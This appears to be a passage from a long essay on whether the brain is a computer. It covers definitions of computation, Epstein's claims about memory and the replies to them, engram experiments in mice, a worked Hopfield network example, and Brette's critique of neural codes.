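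To illustrate Putnam's argument, suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. Heat, light and vibration keep altering a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If its conditions in four successive seconds are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄, we can define "state A" as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and "state B" as "*r*₂ or *r*₄". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. The same kind of definition works for any finite sequence of states.

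The Australian philosopher David Chalmers rejected the argument. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) holds that the argument shows the need for a proper account of what it takes to implement a computation. On his account, an object implements a computation only if it passes through the right states and would also have gone into the right states if it had started in a different state or received other inputs.

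If the automaton had a button that made it stay in its current state, the labels on the rock wouldn't determine which state the rock would have entered had someone pressed it, because they cover only the four conditions that occurred. A laptop running Wordstar, by contrast, would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key. Chalmers also requires that when an automaton's state has many parts, each part match a separate part of the object. Very few objects meet these requirements for any given complicated program.

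Bishop replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that a weaker version of Putnam's result survives. Over a limited time, any object can still match the states a computer passed through on one run. That is a problem for anyone who thinks the run by itself produces a conscious mind. It matters less here, because having an ability means being able to respond correctly to many situations, including ones that never arise.

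But Chalmers's conditions don't exclude the ball. If someone had thrown it faster, it would have followed a different parabola, as the equation predicts. Under them, almost any object that behaves regularly still computes some function, if only the one that describes its own behaviour.

According to BSPS's *Physical Computation*, a review of the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's 2015 book, he deals with this by defining a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process "vehicles" in accordance with rules. A vehicle is whatever the mechanism works on, such as a string of digits or a varying voltage. Tracing parabolas is not the function of a ball in the way that pumping blood is the function of a heart. The mechanism need not be digital, universal or programmable. It also need not represent anything, since Piccinini separates what a system computes from what its states mean.

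After Piccinini set out his account in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a reader asked whether it is still too broad, because simple enzymes might count as computers. An enzyme has a function and treats different molecules differently. Piccinini can answer that the rules in his account depend only on differences between parts of the vehicle, whatever the vehicle is made of. Voltages, beads or gears could all be used to add by the same rule, but digesting starch depends on the chemistry of the molecules involved.

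This answer matters for the forecasts because, if the brain computes in Piccinini's sense, some other material could in principle follow the same rules. That is most of what the separability premise asserts, so anyone who says the brain computes in his sense has accepted most of the premise and needs evidence for it.

Unlike Piccinini, Maley thinks that computing is the manipulation of representations, and that the mechanism must respond to the property that does the representing. Someone who rubs out the top half of a chalked "86" has changed a representation of a number but hasn't computed anything. In a digital circuit that stores 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero for each 0, computing means changing the voltages, and warming the circuit with a hair dryer doesn't count. An analog computer might represent the same number with 86 volts. Human computers also used slide rules,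 which are neither universal nor programmable, so Maley thinks that Richards and Lillicrap on one side and Brette on the other all require too much of a computer.

Maley's example from nature is the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by sound. Nerve cells in the moth's ear fire faster as a bat's calls get louder. The moth steers away from the sound when the firing is slow, and flies erratically or folds its wings when it is fast. Maley takes the firing rate to represent how close the bat is, and the circuit that turns that rate into a movement to be computing. Critics can dispute whether a firing rate represents anything, which is a question about neural codes. But he is right that his claim could be false, so it is more than a choice of words.

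### How the definitions sort six cases

Each column of the table is one test for being a computer: the loose formal definition, Richards and Lillicrap's universal machine, the desktop picture, Brette's programmable machine, and Piccinini's mechanism with a function. A neural-network chip is a chip built to run artificial neural networks.

| Case | A computable function describes what it does | It could in theory compute any computable function | It is a human-made machine that works step by step | A user can program it | Its function is to process inputs by a rule |
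|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thrown ball | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Person with pencil and paper | Yes | Yes | No, though she works step by step | Yes | Yes, while calculating |
| Pile of transistors | Yes | Only if rewiring counts | No | No | No |
| Cat | Probably | Nobody has shown it | No | No | Yes, if its nervous system follows such rules |
| Neural-network chip | Yes | Yes, if the network has loops and enough memory | Only partly, since it does much in parallel | Yes, if the user can load new weights | Yes |

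The choice among the four stricter definitions makes no difference for the laptop and the ball. It matters most for the cat, and this is a problem because most of what a human brain does is closer to what a cat's brain does than to long division. Richards and Lillicrap are right that much of the disagreement is about words. Two people may agree about everything that happens inside a cat, yet one says it is not a computer because nobody can program it, and the other says it is one because its neurons process signals by rules. But whether its neurons do process signals by rules is a question of fact that no definition can settle.

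The philosopher Andrew Richmond goes further in *How Computation Explains* (2022). He argues that neuroscientists gain little by deciding whether the brain counts as a computer, and that what matters is whether ideas from computer science help them understand it. He thinks these ideas are more useful in neuroscience than in studying the weather or the solar system, because they help researchers model how a brain does something.

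### Why the forecasts don't need a programmable brain

Kurzweil's forecast requires the brain to have procedures that someone could state, but only the computer that reproduces them has to be programmable. An old adding machine can't be programmed, but an engineer could still open it, work out how it carries the one, and write a program that does the same on a laptop.

Similarly, if Maley describes the moth correctly, a robot builder could copy its rule for escaping from bats, even though nobody can teach a moth a different rule. Whether the brain is programmable matters for a different kind of forecast, such as the prediction that people will one day load a new skill into their heads as they load an app onto a phone.

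Even if Richards and Lillicrap were entirely right, the forecast would gain little support. You cannot work out which program a laptop is running from the fact that it is a universal machine. Similarly, a person with a pencil could carry out any algorithm, but that does not help us find the algorithm by which she recognises a face, or show that there is one.

Brette has other arguments that do bear on the forecast, and programmability takes up only part of one chapter of *The Brain, In Theory*. Throughout the book, he argues that engineers' concepts, including neural codes, information and prediction, suit organisms badly. He proposes instead to see the brain as "a self-organized, developing community of living entities". He told Brain Inspired that neurons are living units, not components, and that thinking is a kind of collective behaviour among them. If he is right, a list of operations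 is the wrong form for an explanation of the brain, and the procedure premise fails whether or not anyone can program a brain.

Brette's research on *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, shows the approach he would use instead. When the cell bumps into something, the contact changes the voltage across its membrane. If the change is large enough, the cell produces an electrical spike, the hairs reverse, and it backs away and sets off in another direction. A touch at the rear makes it speed up. Brette can model the whole loop, from the obstacle to the voltage to the movement and back, without asking what the spike stands for.

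The example also leaves much open, since a robot builder might be able to copy a model of that loop. Brette told the interviewer that nothing in current AI remotely resembles an autonomous agent with its own goals. He said he was sceptical but agnostic about whether engineers could in principle build one, because he did not think he had a very good argument either way.

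## Whether the brain stores memories

Brette doubts that neurons can hold a symbol steady long enough to work with it. Epstein claims more broadly that the brain never stores a word, a picture or a memory for any length of time. If he is right, the information-processing view is false under every definition of a computer, because it requires the brain to keep some of what it takes in and use it later.

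### The syllogism

Epstein blames the information-processing view on the faulty syllogism that because all computers can behave intelligently and all computers process information, everything that can behave intelligently processes information. The conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that all whales are mammals that live in the sea doesn't make a herring a mammal.

Epstein credits nobody with this argument. Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, answered in Freethought Blogs' *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) that nobody believes even its first premise, that all computers can behave intelligently. He sees hardly any intelligence in a simple computer with two states that can only tell whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. He argued instead that anything that processes and stores information is a computer, and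 that people do both, since they can add and multiply and he can remember his birthdate. This argument is valid, but it can't persuade Epstein, who denies that remembering a birthdate involves storing anything.

Other defenders argue from experimental results. A defence excerpted in SelfAwarePatterns' *The brain is a computer, but what is a computer?* (2019) treats "the brain computes X" as a formula for generating hypotheses. Each choice of X gives a precise claim that experimenters can test, and several such claims have strong support. Shallit teaches an example in his algorithms course. People spot a red R among green Rs almost instantly, whether there are ten letters or a thousand, but they have trouble finding a green R among green Ls, red Rs and red Ls. A search that checks every letter at once should take the same time however many there are, while a search that checks them in turn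 should take longer as letters are added. Someone who holds the information-processing view for reasons like these can agree that the syllogism is bad and still keep the view.

### The dollar bill

Epstein's main evidence is a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill on the blackboard in as much detail as possible, then covers the drawing, tapes a real bill to the board and asks for a second drawing. For his essay, Epstein had Jinny Hyun, an intern at his institute, do the same. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but her drawing from memory was far worse than the one she copied from a real bill.

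The argument has three premises, and he leaves the middle one implicit:

1. A computer that stores a picture keeps an exact copy, which can last unchanged even with the power off.
2. If the brain stored a dollar bill that way, someone who had seen thousands of bills could retrieve the copy and draw it accurately.
3. People who have seen thousands of bills draw them badly from memory.

He concludes that the brain contains no representation of a dollar bill and that a thousand years of neuroscience will never find one.

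Epstein accepts that seeing dollar bills changed Hyun's brain, since otherwise her first drawing would probably have looked nothing like a bill. He says the change let her partly re-experience seeing one. Likewise, he says, when someone learns a song, their brain "has simply changed in an orderly way". In his view, they retrieve nothing when they sing it, just as nobody retrieves a finger movement to tap on a desk. He doesn't say what the change is, and writes that nobody has the slightest idea. But if nobody knows how the brain changes, it is hard to see how he can be sure that the change isn't a form of storage. In *Your Brain Is Not a Computer. It Is a Transducer* (2021), he proposed that the brain converts signals between this world and another realm, while admitting that hard evidence is lacking.

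Epstein also anticipates the objection that Hyun had never tried to memorise a bill and might have drawn it well if she had. He replies that even then her brain would hold no image. She would only be better prepared to draw one, as a pianist gets better at a concerto without "inhaling a copy of the sheet music". The drawings therefore matter less than they seem to. The third premise would be false of a student who had memorised the bill, yet Epstein would still deny that she had stored it. He needs another reason for denying it, and here he offers only the comparison with the pianist.

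### What a bad drawing rules out

The biologist P. Z. Myers replied within days in *What is a “computer”?*, on Freethought Blogs. He agreed that nobody carries around a detailed photograph of a dollar bill, but thought this mattered only if somebody claimed that the brain is a laptop. He wrote that people have "a more complex hierarchy of associations". He had just landed in Seoul and changed some dollars. The Korean notes had unfamiliar colours, numbers and faces, but he knew at once that they were money because they were soft rectangles of paper with digits, a portrait and finely printed patterns. At home he could pick out quarters and dimes by touch, but to pay in Korea he had to examine each note and count the zeros. He concluded that he had internal representations of American money, which didn't give him the same help with Korean money.

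Epstein's first premise is about copies of data, but his argument needs copies of the thing that the data describe. A computer could store the words "green rectangle, portrait in the middle, a 1 in each corner" in about 60 bytes, compared with the million in Epstein's photograph of his cat. It could copy those 60 bytes perfectly for years, and a program that drew a bill from them would still draw it badly. So a bad drawing rules out an exact picture that the person can consult, but it doesn't rule out a record that leaves out most of the detail. Epstein says recognising is easier than recalling because it is difficult to relive an experience. A partial record would also explain the difference, since 60 bytes are enough to tell a bill from a bus ticket but too few to draw one well.

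Shallit tried the exercise himself. He can draw a rough dollar bill, but he can't draw a crystal of fletcherite, a mineral he has never seen even in a picture. Likewise, he couldn't say the name "Epstein" at birth and now he can, so something in his brain must have changed. He thinks it is reasonable to say that whatever changed "stores" the word. Epstein agrees that the brain changed but rejects the word "stores".

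Many scientists mean only this by storage. The German scholar Richard Semon proposed in 1904 that experiences cause lasting changes in particular neurons and that reactivating those neurons brings the memory back. He called the lasting change an engram. *United states of amnesia*, a 2018 review, uses his terms to introduce memory research.

A critic can object that this counts too many changes as storage. Lifting weights changes a muscle in an orderly way that later lets a person lift more, but nobody says the muscle stores a memory of the workout. The change isn't specific enough, because the muscle mostly just gets stronger whether the person lifts a barbell or a sack of potatoes, and its condition wouldn't show which one she had used. A change counts as storage if different experiences leave different changes and the difference shows up later in what the person recalls. Experiments have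 to determine whether brains change in this specific way, but a small example can show whether such a change needs to contain a copy of anything.

### A network that stores two patterns without a copy of either

In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield described a kind of network that recovers whole patterns from damaged ones. Its units are threshold units like those of McCulloch and Pitts, except that they count as +1 when on and −1 when off. Every pair of units shares one connection with a single weight. When a unit is updated, it switches on if the weighted total of the other units' values is above zero and off if it is below.

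Suppose six units have to store two patterns:

A = (+, +, +, −, −, −)

B = (+, −, +, −, +, −)

Six units have 15 connections. The rule for the weight between units *i* and *j* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢ*A*ⱼ + *B*ᵢ*B*ⱼ.

Each product is +1 if the two units match in that pattern and −1 if they differ. The weight is therefore 2 if the units match in both patterns, −2 if they differ in both, and 0 if they match in one and differ in the other.

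| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Unit 2 | | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | | | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Unit 4 | | | | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 5 | | | | | 0 |

Now start the network from A with its first unit flipped: (−, +, +, −, −, −). The total for unit 1 is

0 × (+1) + 2 × (+1) + (−2) × (−1) + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6.

Since 6 is above zero, unit 1 switches on and the network is back at A. Updating any other unit changes nothing, so the network reaches A whatever order the units are updated in, and then stays there. If it starts from B with the first unit flipped, the total for unit 1 is again 6, and the same 15 weights restore B.

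Someone who opened this network would not find a copy of A. The units hold only their current state. Each of the fifteen weights is the sum of one part from A and one from B, so no weight belongs to A alone, and in eight of them the two parts cancel out. Epstein says that nobody will ever find Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain, and in the same sense nobody will ever find A in this network, which has only changed in an orderly way. But anyone who knows the updating rule can work out from the weights that the network will settle into A or B, so the weights do contain the information.

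The network tolerates some damage. Cutting the connection between units 1 and 3 lowers unit 1's total from 6 to 4, but the unit still switches on. Shallit made the same point about larger artificial networks, which can lose parts without losing everything they have learned.

The network also makes mistakes. The state (+, −, +, −, −, −) differs from both A and B by one unit. If unit 2 updates first, the network settles into A, and if unit 5 updates first, it settles into B. It can also settle into the mirror images of A and B, with every unit reversed, although it was never given those patterns. So a system can store memories and still recall them poorly, or even recall something that never happened.

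None of this shows that brains work like Hopfield's network, but there is some evidence of a similar change in animals. *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons* (2024) reports that when rats learned to fear something, connections became stronger between the neurons in the lateral amygdala that the learning had recruited.

### Reactivating the cells of a memory

Four years before Epstein's essay, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, tested Semon's idea directly in mice. They worked on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for many kinds of memory. They genetically altered the mice so that active neurons would make a protein that causes a cell to fire under blue light. An antibiotic in the animals' food stopped neurons from making the protein, so the researchers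 could choose when neurons were tagged with it.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (2014) describes the experiment. The mice first explored box A while on the antibiotic. Mice freeze when frightened, but these froze very little, with or without the light. The researchers then stopped the antibiotic, gave the mice foot shocks in box B, and put them back on it. A day later they returned the mice to box A, where they had never been shocked, and the mice froze when the light was on. Mice that had visited box B without receiving shocks did not freeze, although they had a similar proportion of tagged cells. Neither did mice that had received shocks but whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein.

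Researchers can also create memories of events that never took place. *Catching the engram* describes a 2012 experiment in which Garner and colleagues tagged the cells that were active when mice were in one box, then used a drug to switch those cells on while the mice received shocks in a second box. Afterwards the mice froze only when they were in the second box with the tagged cells switched on, as if they had learned to fear a mixture of the two places. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez, Liu and colleagues did something similar with light, and their mice froze in the original box, where they had never received a shock.

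*Engram neurons*, a 2023 review, covers studies that ran the reverse experiment, in which researchers destroyed or silenced the neurons recruited to a memory. The animals lost that memory but could still learn new things.

The results hardest for Epstein to explain concern forgotten memories. Mice that learn something at 17 days old normally forget it by adulthood. For *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers gave mice shocks at that age and tagged the active cells. At 63 days old, the mice behaved normally in a new box until light activated the tagged cells, and then they froze. In mice with a condition like early Alzheimer's disease, according to the review *Optogenetics*, activating the tagged cells brought back a lost memory, which suggests that the animals had stored it but could not retrieve it. *Restoring access to long-term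 social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) reports a similar result for mice that had met another mouse but later treated it as a stranger. Light on the tagged cells restored the recognition, which lasted at least two days without further light.

Epstein's account doesn't explain this, because he says that people simply sing or recite, with no retrieval. For 46 days, the young mice carried a change that did not show in their behaviour until the experimenters reactivated it. We can naturally describe this as a stored memory that the mice could not retrieve. If we say only that the brain "changed in an orderly way", we need another way to distinguish mice that have lost the change from mice that still have it but can't use it.

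### What the newest experiments add

Most earlier methods tagged every cell that was active over a period of minutes or hours. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a tool that tags a cell only if it is active while a light shines on it, which let them isolate bouts of activity a few seconds long. They worked on CA1, another part of the hippocampus, and tagged cells in separate groups of mice before the shock (12 mice), during it (8), while the mice froze (14), or while they moved about between freezes (8).

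The next day, in a neutral box, light brought back the fear only when it activated cells tagged during the shock or the freezing. The groups had similar proportions of tagged cells, so the effect depended on which cells the light activated rather than how many. In the original box, only silencing these same two kinds of cells made the mice freeze less.

Two controls make it unlikely that the light was only triggering pain or a freezing reflex. Mice that get a shock the moment they enter a box don't learn to fear the box, and reactivating the cells that were active during the shock had no effect. Mice also freeze by instinct at a threat overhead, and reactivating the cells that were active during those freezes had no effect either.

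The cells active in the minutes before the shock, when the mouse is learning what the box is like, could not bring the fear back. Yet when Pouget and colleagues silenced CA1 during those minutes, the mice remembered the box poorly the next day. To explain this, Pouget's team suggests that the shock may rearrange which cells represent the box.

In the preprint *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (2023, revised December 2025), Jou, Hurtado and colleagues looked at what the light does to the rest of the network. They used shocks to train mice over four days to stay out of one zone of a circular arena, and tagged the cells that were active in a further session. Two weeks later they put the mice in a similar arena where they had never received a shock. When the light came on, the seven mice with tagged memory cells avoided the part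 of the arena that corresponded to the shock zone. Six mice whose tags came from the harmless arena, and four without the light-sensitive protein, wandered everywhere. Each mouse had developed its own way of avoiding the zone during training, and the light brought back that mouse's way. A general feeling of fear would not do that, so this is good evidence that the change is specific.

The recordings were more surprising, because the light affected tagged and untagged cells about equally. In mice running for food, it increased the firing of 22 per cent of tagged cells and 19 per cent of untagged ones. If the light worked like a playback button, the tagged cells should have followed its rhythm while the others carried on as before. Place cells, which fire when a mouse is in a particular spot, kept firing in the same spots. Cells that had tended to fire together mostly still did. Jou and colleagues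 conclude that the light prompts the network to fall back into patterns it already has. Hopfield's network does much the same when it turns a damaged version of A into A. Jou and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they recorded while the mice ran for food or had their heads held still, not while the light was making the mice avoid the zone.

They urge caution about reading such experiments as simple cause and effect, as does *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026), a critical review that describes as "tacit" the view that researchers have already discovered engrams. It sets out rival accounts, which place the information either in the strengths of synapses or in the pattern of connections between neurons. Reactivating cells with light can't show which account is right, because the cells fire either way. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*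 (2022) found that the cells for one memory lie in many regions. Epstein cites the involvement of many regions as evidence against storage, and finds it "preposterous" that a single neuron could hold a memory, but the Hopfield example shows that a memory can be spread out and still be stored.

The experiments also did not show that researchers can read a memory from the brain, which matters for the discoverability premise. They knew which memory the tagged cells belonged to because they had chosen when to tag them. Nobody in these studies examined the brain of an unfamiliar mouse and worked out what it was afraid of. Triggering a memory doesn't require being able to read it, just as a person can play a tape without being able to tell from its magnetic pattern what music is on it.

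### Recall as reconstruction

Epstein has better support when he cites the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett described asking English readers to retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after delays of minutes to years. Their versions got shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the ghosts tended to lose their importance or vanish. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild the past from fragments, guided by their attitudes and what they already know, rather than reviving fixed traces.

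This is strong evidence against the picture Epstein attacks, in which remembering means fetching a file. It also suggests that no clean boundary separates a person's memory of one story from the rest of what she knows. Epstein infers from Bartlett that "no 'copy' of the story is ever made", and he is probably right. But it doesn't follow that the brain kept no information about the story. People who never heard "The War of the Ghosts" can't produce even a distorted version of it, and rebuilding needs some material to start from.

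### Patterns that drift

Recordings of the same neurons over several weeks have given the critics better evidence. In 2013 a team led by Mark Schnitzer at Stanford reported on mice that kept returning to a familiar place. Each day a different set of CA1 cells represented the place, and any two days' sets shared only about 15 to 25 per cent of their cells. In 2017 Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues at Harvard reported a similar change in another part of the brain, the parietal cortex. Their mice learned to navigate a virtual maze and kept doing it well, even though most of the neurons changed what they responded to over several weeks. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift.

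Drift is a problem for the view that a memory is a fixed pattern of activity in fixed cells, and it complicates the engram experiments. *Optogenetics* describes work by Denny and colleagues, who found that mice returning to a familiar place reactivated more of the original cells than mice in a new place did, but that this difference disappeared with time. Stimulating the original cells with light can still bring back a memory weeks later, as it did in the mice that had learned their fear at 17 days old, but that doesn't show that ordinary recall still depends on those cells by then.

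Defenders of storage can partly answer this with the Stanford study, in which the cells that reappeared kept the same place fields, meaning they still fired at the same spots. That was enough to preserve an accurate representation of the place for weeks. A computer also moves files around its disk without losing them, but it keeps an index of where each file has gone, and nobody has found an equivalent in the brain. The relations between cells might stay the same while individual cells come and go, but Jou and colleagues showed this only for a period of light stimulation, not for weeks.

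How much drift matters to a forecast depends on what the forecaster wants to copy. To build something that learns the way the six-unit network does, an engineer needs only the rules for setting the weights and updating the units. A particular network's 15 weights matter only for copying what that network has learned. Kurzweil's reverse-engineering forecast requires researchers to find rules, so it could still come true even if what individual neurons do drifts a good deal. But researchers have to infer those rules from recordings, which is harder if what the neurons do changes from month to month.

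## Whether neurons carry a code

The researchers who discovered drift described each cell by what it responds to, such as one spot in a box or one stretch of a maze. Neuroscientists call this kind of correspondence a neural code. They have looked for neural codes since the 1920s, when the physiologist Edgar Adrian showed that a sensory nerve fibre fires faster as the stimulus gets stronger. Brette (2018) argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that "code" is a misleading metaphor for these correspondences. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with 27 commentaries and his reply. The dispute bears on the discoverability premise because such correspondences make up much of what researchers collect from living brains.

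### A cell that responds to direction

Many cells in a monkey's visual cortex fire fastest when something moves in one particular direction. An experimenter can find a cell's preferred direction by showing the monkey patches of drifting dots and counting the spikes for each direction. Suppose that the cell's firing rate, in spikes per second, is

*r* = 30 + 20 cos(*θ* − 90°),

where *θ* is the direction of the dots, with 0° for rightward and 90° for upward motion. The cell fires 50 times a second when the dots move up, 30 times when they move left or right, and 10 times when they move down.

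The experimenter can now work backwards. If she sees 50 spikes in a second, she knows that the dots moved up. If she sees 40, they moved at either 30° or 150°, since both are 60° away from upward. She can tell these apart with a second cell that prefers rightward motion, because it fires about 47 times a second at 30° and about 13 times at 150°. Neuroscientists call a correspondence that combines many cells a population code.

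*Neural coding*, Brette's (2019) reply to the commentaries, quotes a stricter definition from one of the commentators, Merker. Merker defines a code as a set of rules that match items in two domains, where other matches would have worked just as well. In the genetic code, for example, each triplet of nucleotides corresponds to an amino acid. Molecules in every living cell make these matches, and did so for billions of years before any biologist knew about them. The dispute over neural codes is about whether anything in the brain similarly uses the match between 50 spikes a second and upward motion.

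### Three senses of "information"

People who defend neural codes often say that a cell's firing carries information about the stimulus. That can mean at least three things.

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined information as a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the dots move up or down equally often, and the cell fires a strong burst on nine in ten upward trials and one in ten downward trials. Someone who hasn't seen the cell's response has one bit of uncertainty about the direction, the same as for a fair coin toss. Once she has seen it, her remaining uncertainty is

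−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the firing carries about 0.53 bits. A cell that did the opposite, bursting for downward motion, would also carry 0.53 bits. Shannon's measure gives the strength of the relation between firing and motion, but not which response goes with which direction.

To conclude from a burst that the dots moved up, a person also needs to know that this cell prefers upward motion. That knowledge is a key, like the table in a code book. The experimenter has the key because she chose the directions and recorded the cell's response to each. For her, the burst is information about the dots' motion, just as a falling barometer is information about rain for someone who knows that rain usually follows.

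An animal has no list of stimuli to compare with its spikes, but it can act and register what happens next. When it turns its eyes right, the whole scene slides left, whereas only part of the scene moves when another animal walks past. The American psychologist James Gibson called lawful relations like these "information", though Brette notes that he did so only for lack of a better term. Brette's own idea of information is similar. He means knowledge that an organism builds up about its surroundings, much as scientists build up theirs.

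### Brette's argument

Brette argues that neuroscientists find neural codes by using their own knowledge of the stimulus, then write as if the brain had that knowledge too. An experimenter presents a known stimulus to a monkey and records the spikes that follow. She can treat the spikes as signs of that stimulus, but to the monkey they are just brain activity, which depends on the surroundings without having to be a map of them. Neuroscientists who say that the brain "decodes" or "reads" the spikes are attributing their own position to the animal. The brain doesn't literally turn its activity back into degrees of motion, and Brette asks what reading could mean when the brain's reading would itself consist of that activity.

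The experimenter's table also stops working when conditions change. If the dots dim and every cell fires at 80 per cent of its earlier rate, upward motion produces 40 spikes a second, which the table gives as 30° or 150°. Many sensory cells also adapt, firing less and less during a constant stimulus. The table therefore holds only under the conditions in which she made it, and the spike count alone does not show whether those conditions still hold.

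Defenders can answer that a population solves this. Take four cells that prefer upward, downward, rightward and leftward motion, and call their rates *U*, *D*, *R* and *L*. If dimming multiplies every rate by the same factor *g*, then

*U* − *D* = 40*g* sin *θ* and *R* − *L* = 40*g* cos *θ*.

Dividing *U* − *D* by *R* − *L* gives tan *θ*, and *g* cancels out. With the dim upward dots, *U* − *D* is 32 and *R* − *L* is 0, so the answer is still 90°. Two commentators, Lehky and Sereno, favoured populations for a related reason. Brette replied that a population is no different in kind from a single cell, because a list of numbers has no more structure than one number. To interpret the list, someone still has to know which cell each number came from.

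That reply leaves out one possibility. If *U* excites another cell and *D* inhibits it, the other cell's firing depends on *U* − *D*, although nothing in the brain has looked anything up. The connections take the place of a key. Brette could say that "code" then adds nothing to a description of how the cells affect each other. Even so, a correspondence that the connections use would differ from one that only the experimenter has noticed.

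Brette's last argument is that a correlation between a neuron's firing and something else doesn't show either that the firing produces behaviour or that it does so because of what it correlates with. Heart cells fire faster the faster a person runs, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from them, but nobody thinks they encode speed for the runner. Brette objects more generally to explanations in which one cell's firing causes one piece of behaviour. He thinks such explanations fail even for a set of gears, since each gear turns along with all the others. He calls the view he rejects a "bureaucratic model", in which agents pass encoded forms up and down a chain of command.

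Brette accepts talk of codes for some problems of communication in vision. The eye has to turn light into electric currents, and the optic nerve has only about a million fibres for more than a hundred million light receptors, so one can ask, for instance, how much of the signal is redundant. He doubts that this extends to categories such as "tree", which may be abstractions that a mind constructs rather than properties that the world could send to a brain. Animals in the same surroundings can also have quite different colour vision, so the statistics of the surroundings can't by themselves explain how an eye works.

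### Four of the commentators

C. R. Gallistel, an American psychologist, defended neural codes with the example of animals that navigate by the sun. An insect flying due east, a course of 90°, must keep the sun 60° to its right when the sun stands at 150°. An hour later the sun has moved to about 165°, and the angle must be 75°. Gallistel concludes that the insect's brain must subtract the sun's direction from the desired course, and therefore must encode both angles. Brette answers that Gallistel has described how a scientist would solve the problem and then required the insect to solve it the same way. He blames the use of Marr's three levels, which he says people treat as independent, so they settle on a procedure before anyone has looked at the tissue. Gallistel is right that something in the insect must change as the sun moves. Subtraction is one way to produce that change, and researchers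 can look for it, as they have in the fruit fly's direction circuit.

Schultz and Gava thought that a neural code could be the set of rules by which events in the world correspond to activity in neurons. They rejected the heart example because it did not come from a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette replied that their definition gives no reason to exclude the heart, and that it assumes a stimulus goes in and a response comes out, so that the brain's own activity counts as noise. Schultz and Gava also objected that information "cannot be built". This is a theorem for information in Shannon's sense. If a later cell depends only on the cell in the example, it can't carry more than 0.53 bits about the dots. Brette said that he was defining a different kind of information, and each side is right about its own kind. An animal that learns which events go with its cells' firing gains a key for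 reading the firing, but the firing still carries the same number of bits.

Mirski and Bickhard thought Brette's criticism could go deeper. In their view, an encoding always needs an interpreter who already knows what is at both ends of the correspondence. If researchers explain perception by encodings, they have to explain the interpreter's knowledge by further encodings, without end. Brette agrees, and concludes that representations can't be encodings and must instead be processes of some kind. The claim that every encoding needs such an interpreter is too strong, because molecules match triplets to amino acids without understanding either. But a perception, unlike a protein, can be right or wrong about the world, and Mirski and Bickhard say encodings can't explain this.

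The remaining commentary, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019), came from researchers who build artificial intelligence, including Timothy Lillicrap. He and Richards later argued that the brain is literally a computer. The commentary argued that coding is an insufficient guide for building a machine that learns to reach its goals in a changing environment. As Brette quotes them, the researchers wrote that the richest theoretical insights in their field came from studying "control, optimization, and learning processes". An agent's actions change what it senses next, so it has no fixed set of stimuli to encode. Brette cited the commentary with approval, and it helps his case against codes, but it is hard to reconcile with his later work.

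### What the 2026 book changes

In 2019 Brette mainly criticised one metaphor, neural coding. *The Brain, In Theory* gives neural codes one chapter among several and counts control and optimisation among the engineering concepts that suit organisms badly. His criticism therefore now extends to the ideas that Santoro's team preferred to codes. He also seems less committed to representation. In 2019 he called it an important concept, and some commentators regretted his commitment to it. Middlebrooks (2026), in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, lists it among the notions that Brette finds insufficient to explain cognition.

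The book also uses an argument from his earlier work, that a firing rate is a rate of events and not a state of the brain. In the example, a downstream cell receives individual spikes. In a twentieth of a second, a cell firing at 50 per second sends two or three spikes, and one firing at 40 sends two, so an animal that has to react that fast can't tell the rates apart from one cell. With a hundred similar cells it might, since the totals would be about 250 and 200. The argument is therefore stronger against codes in single cells than against codes in populations.

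Àlex Gómez-Marín reviewed Brette's book for *Nature* and praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks that limit progress in the field". He was already sympathetic to Brette's view, having written in 2019 that neuroscientists turn what they can do into what the animal must do.

### What happens when someone changes the activity

Experimenters can test whether a correspondence matters to the animal. If it does, making the upward-preferring cells fire should make the monkey respond as if it had seen more upward motion. In 1992 Daniel Salzman, William Newsome and colleagues at Stanford reported 139 experiments of this kind. They trained monkeys to report which of two opposite ways a noisy cloud of dots was moving. In the part of the visual cortex they studied, neighbouring cells mostly prefer the same direction, so a weak current from a fine electrode excites many cells with the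 same preference. The researchers applied the current on a random half of the trials. It significantly changed the monkeys' reports in 89 experiments, and in 86 of those the monkeys reported the cells' preferred direction more often.

The experimenters needed their key to predict this result, but the current's effect didn't depend on it. The monkeys' brains must have been connected so that firing in those cells made a report of that direction more likely. The heart fails the same test, because a pacemaker can speed up someone's heartbeat without making them run. This is a better reason to exclude the heart than the one Schultz and Gava offered.

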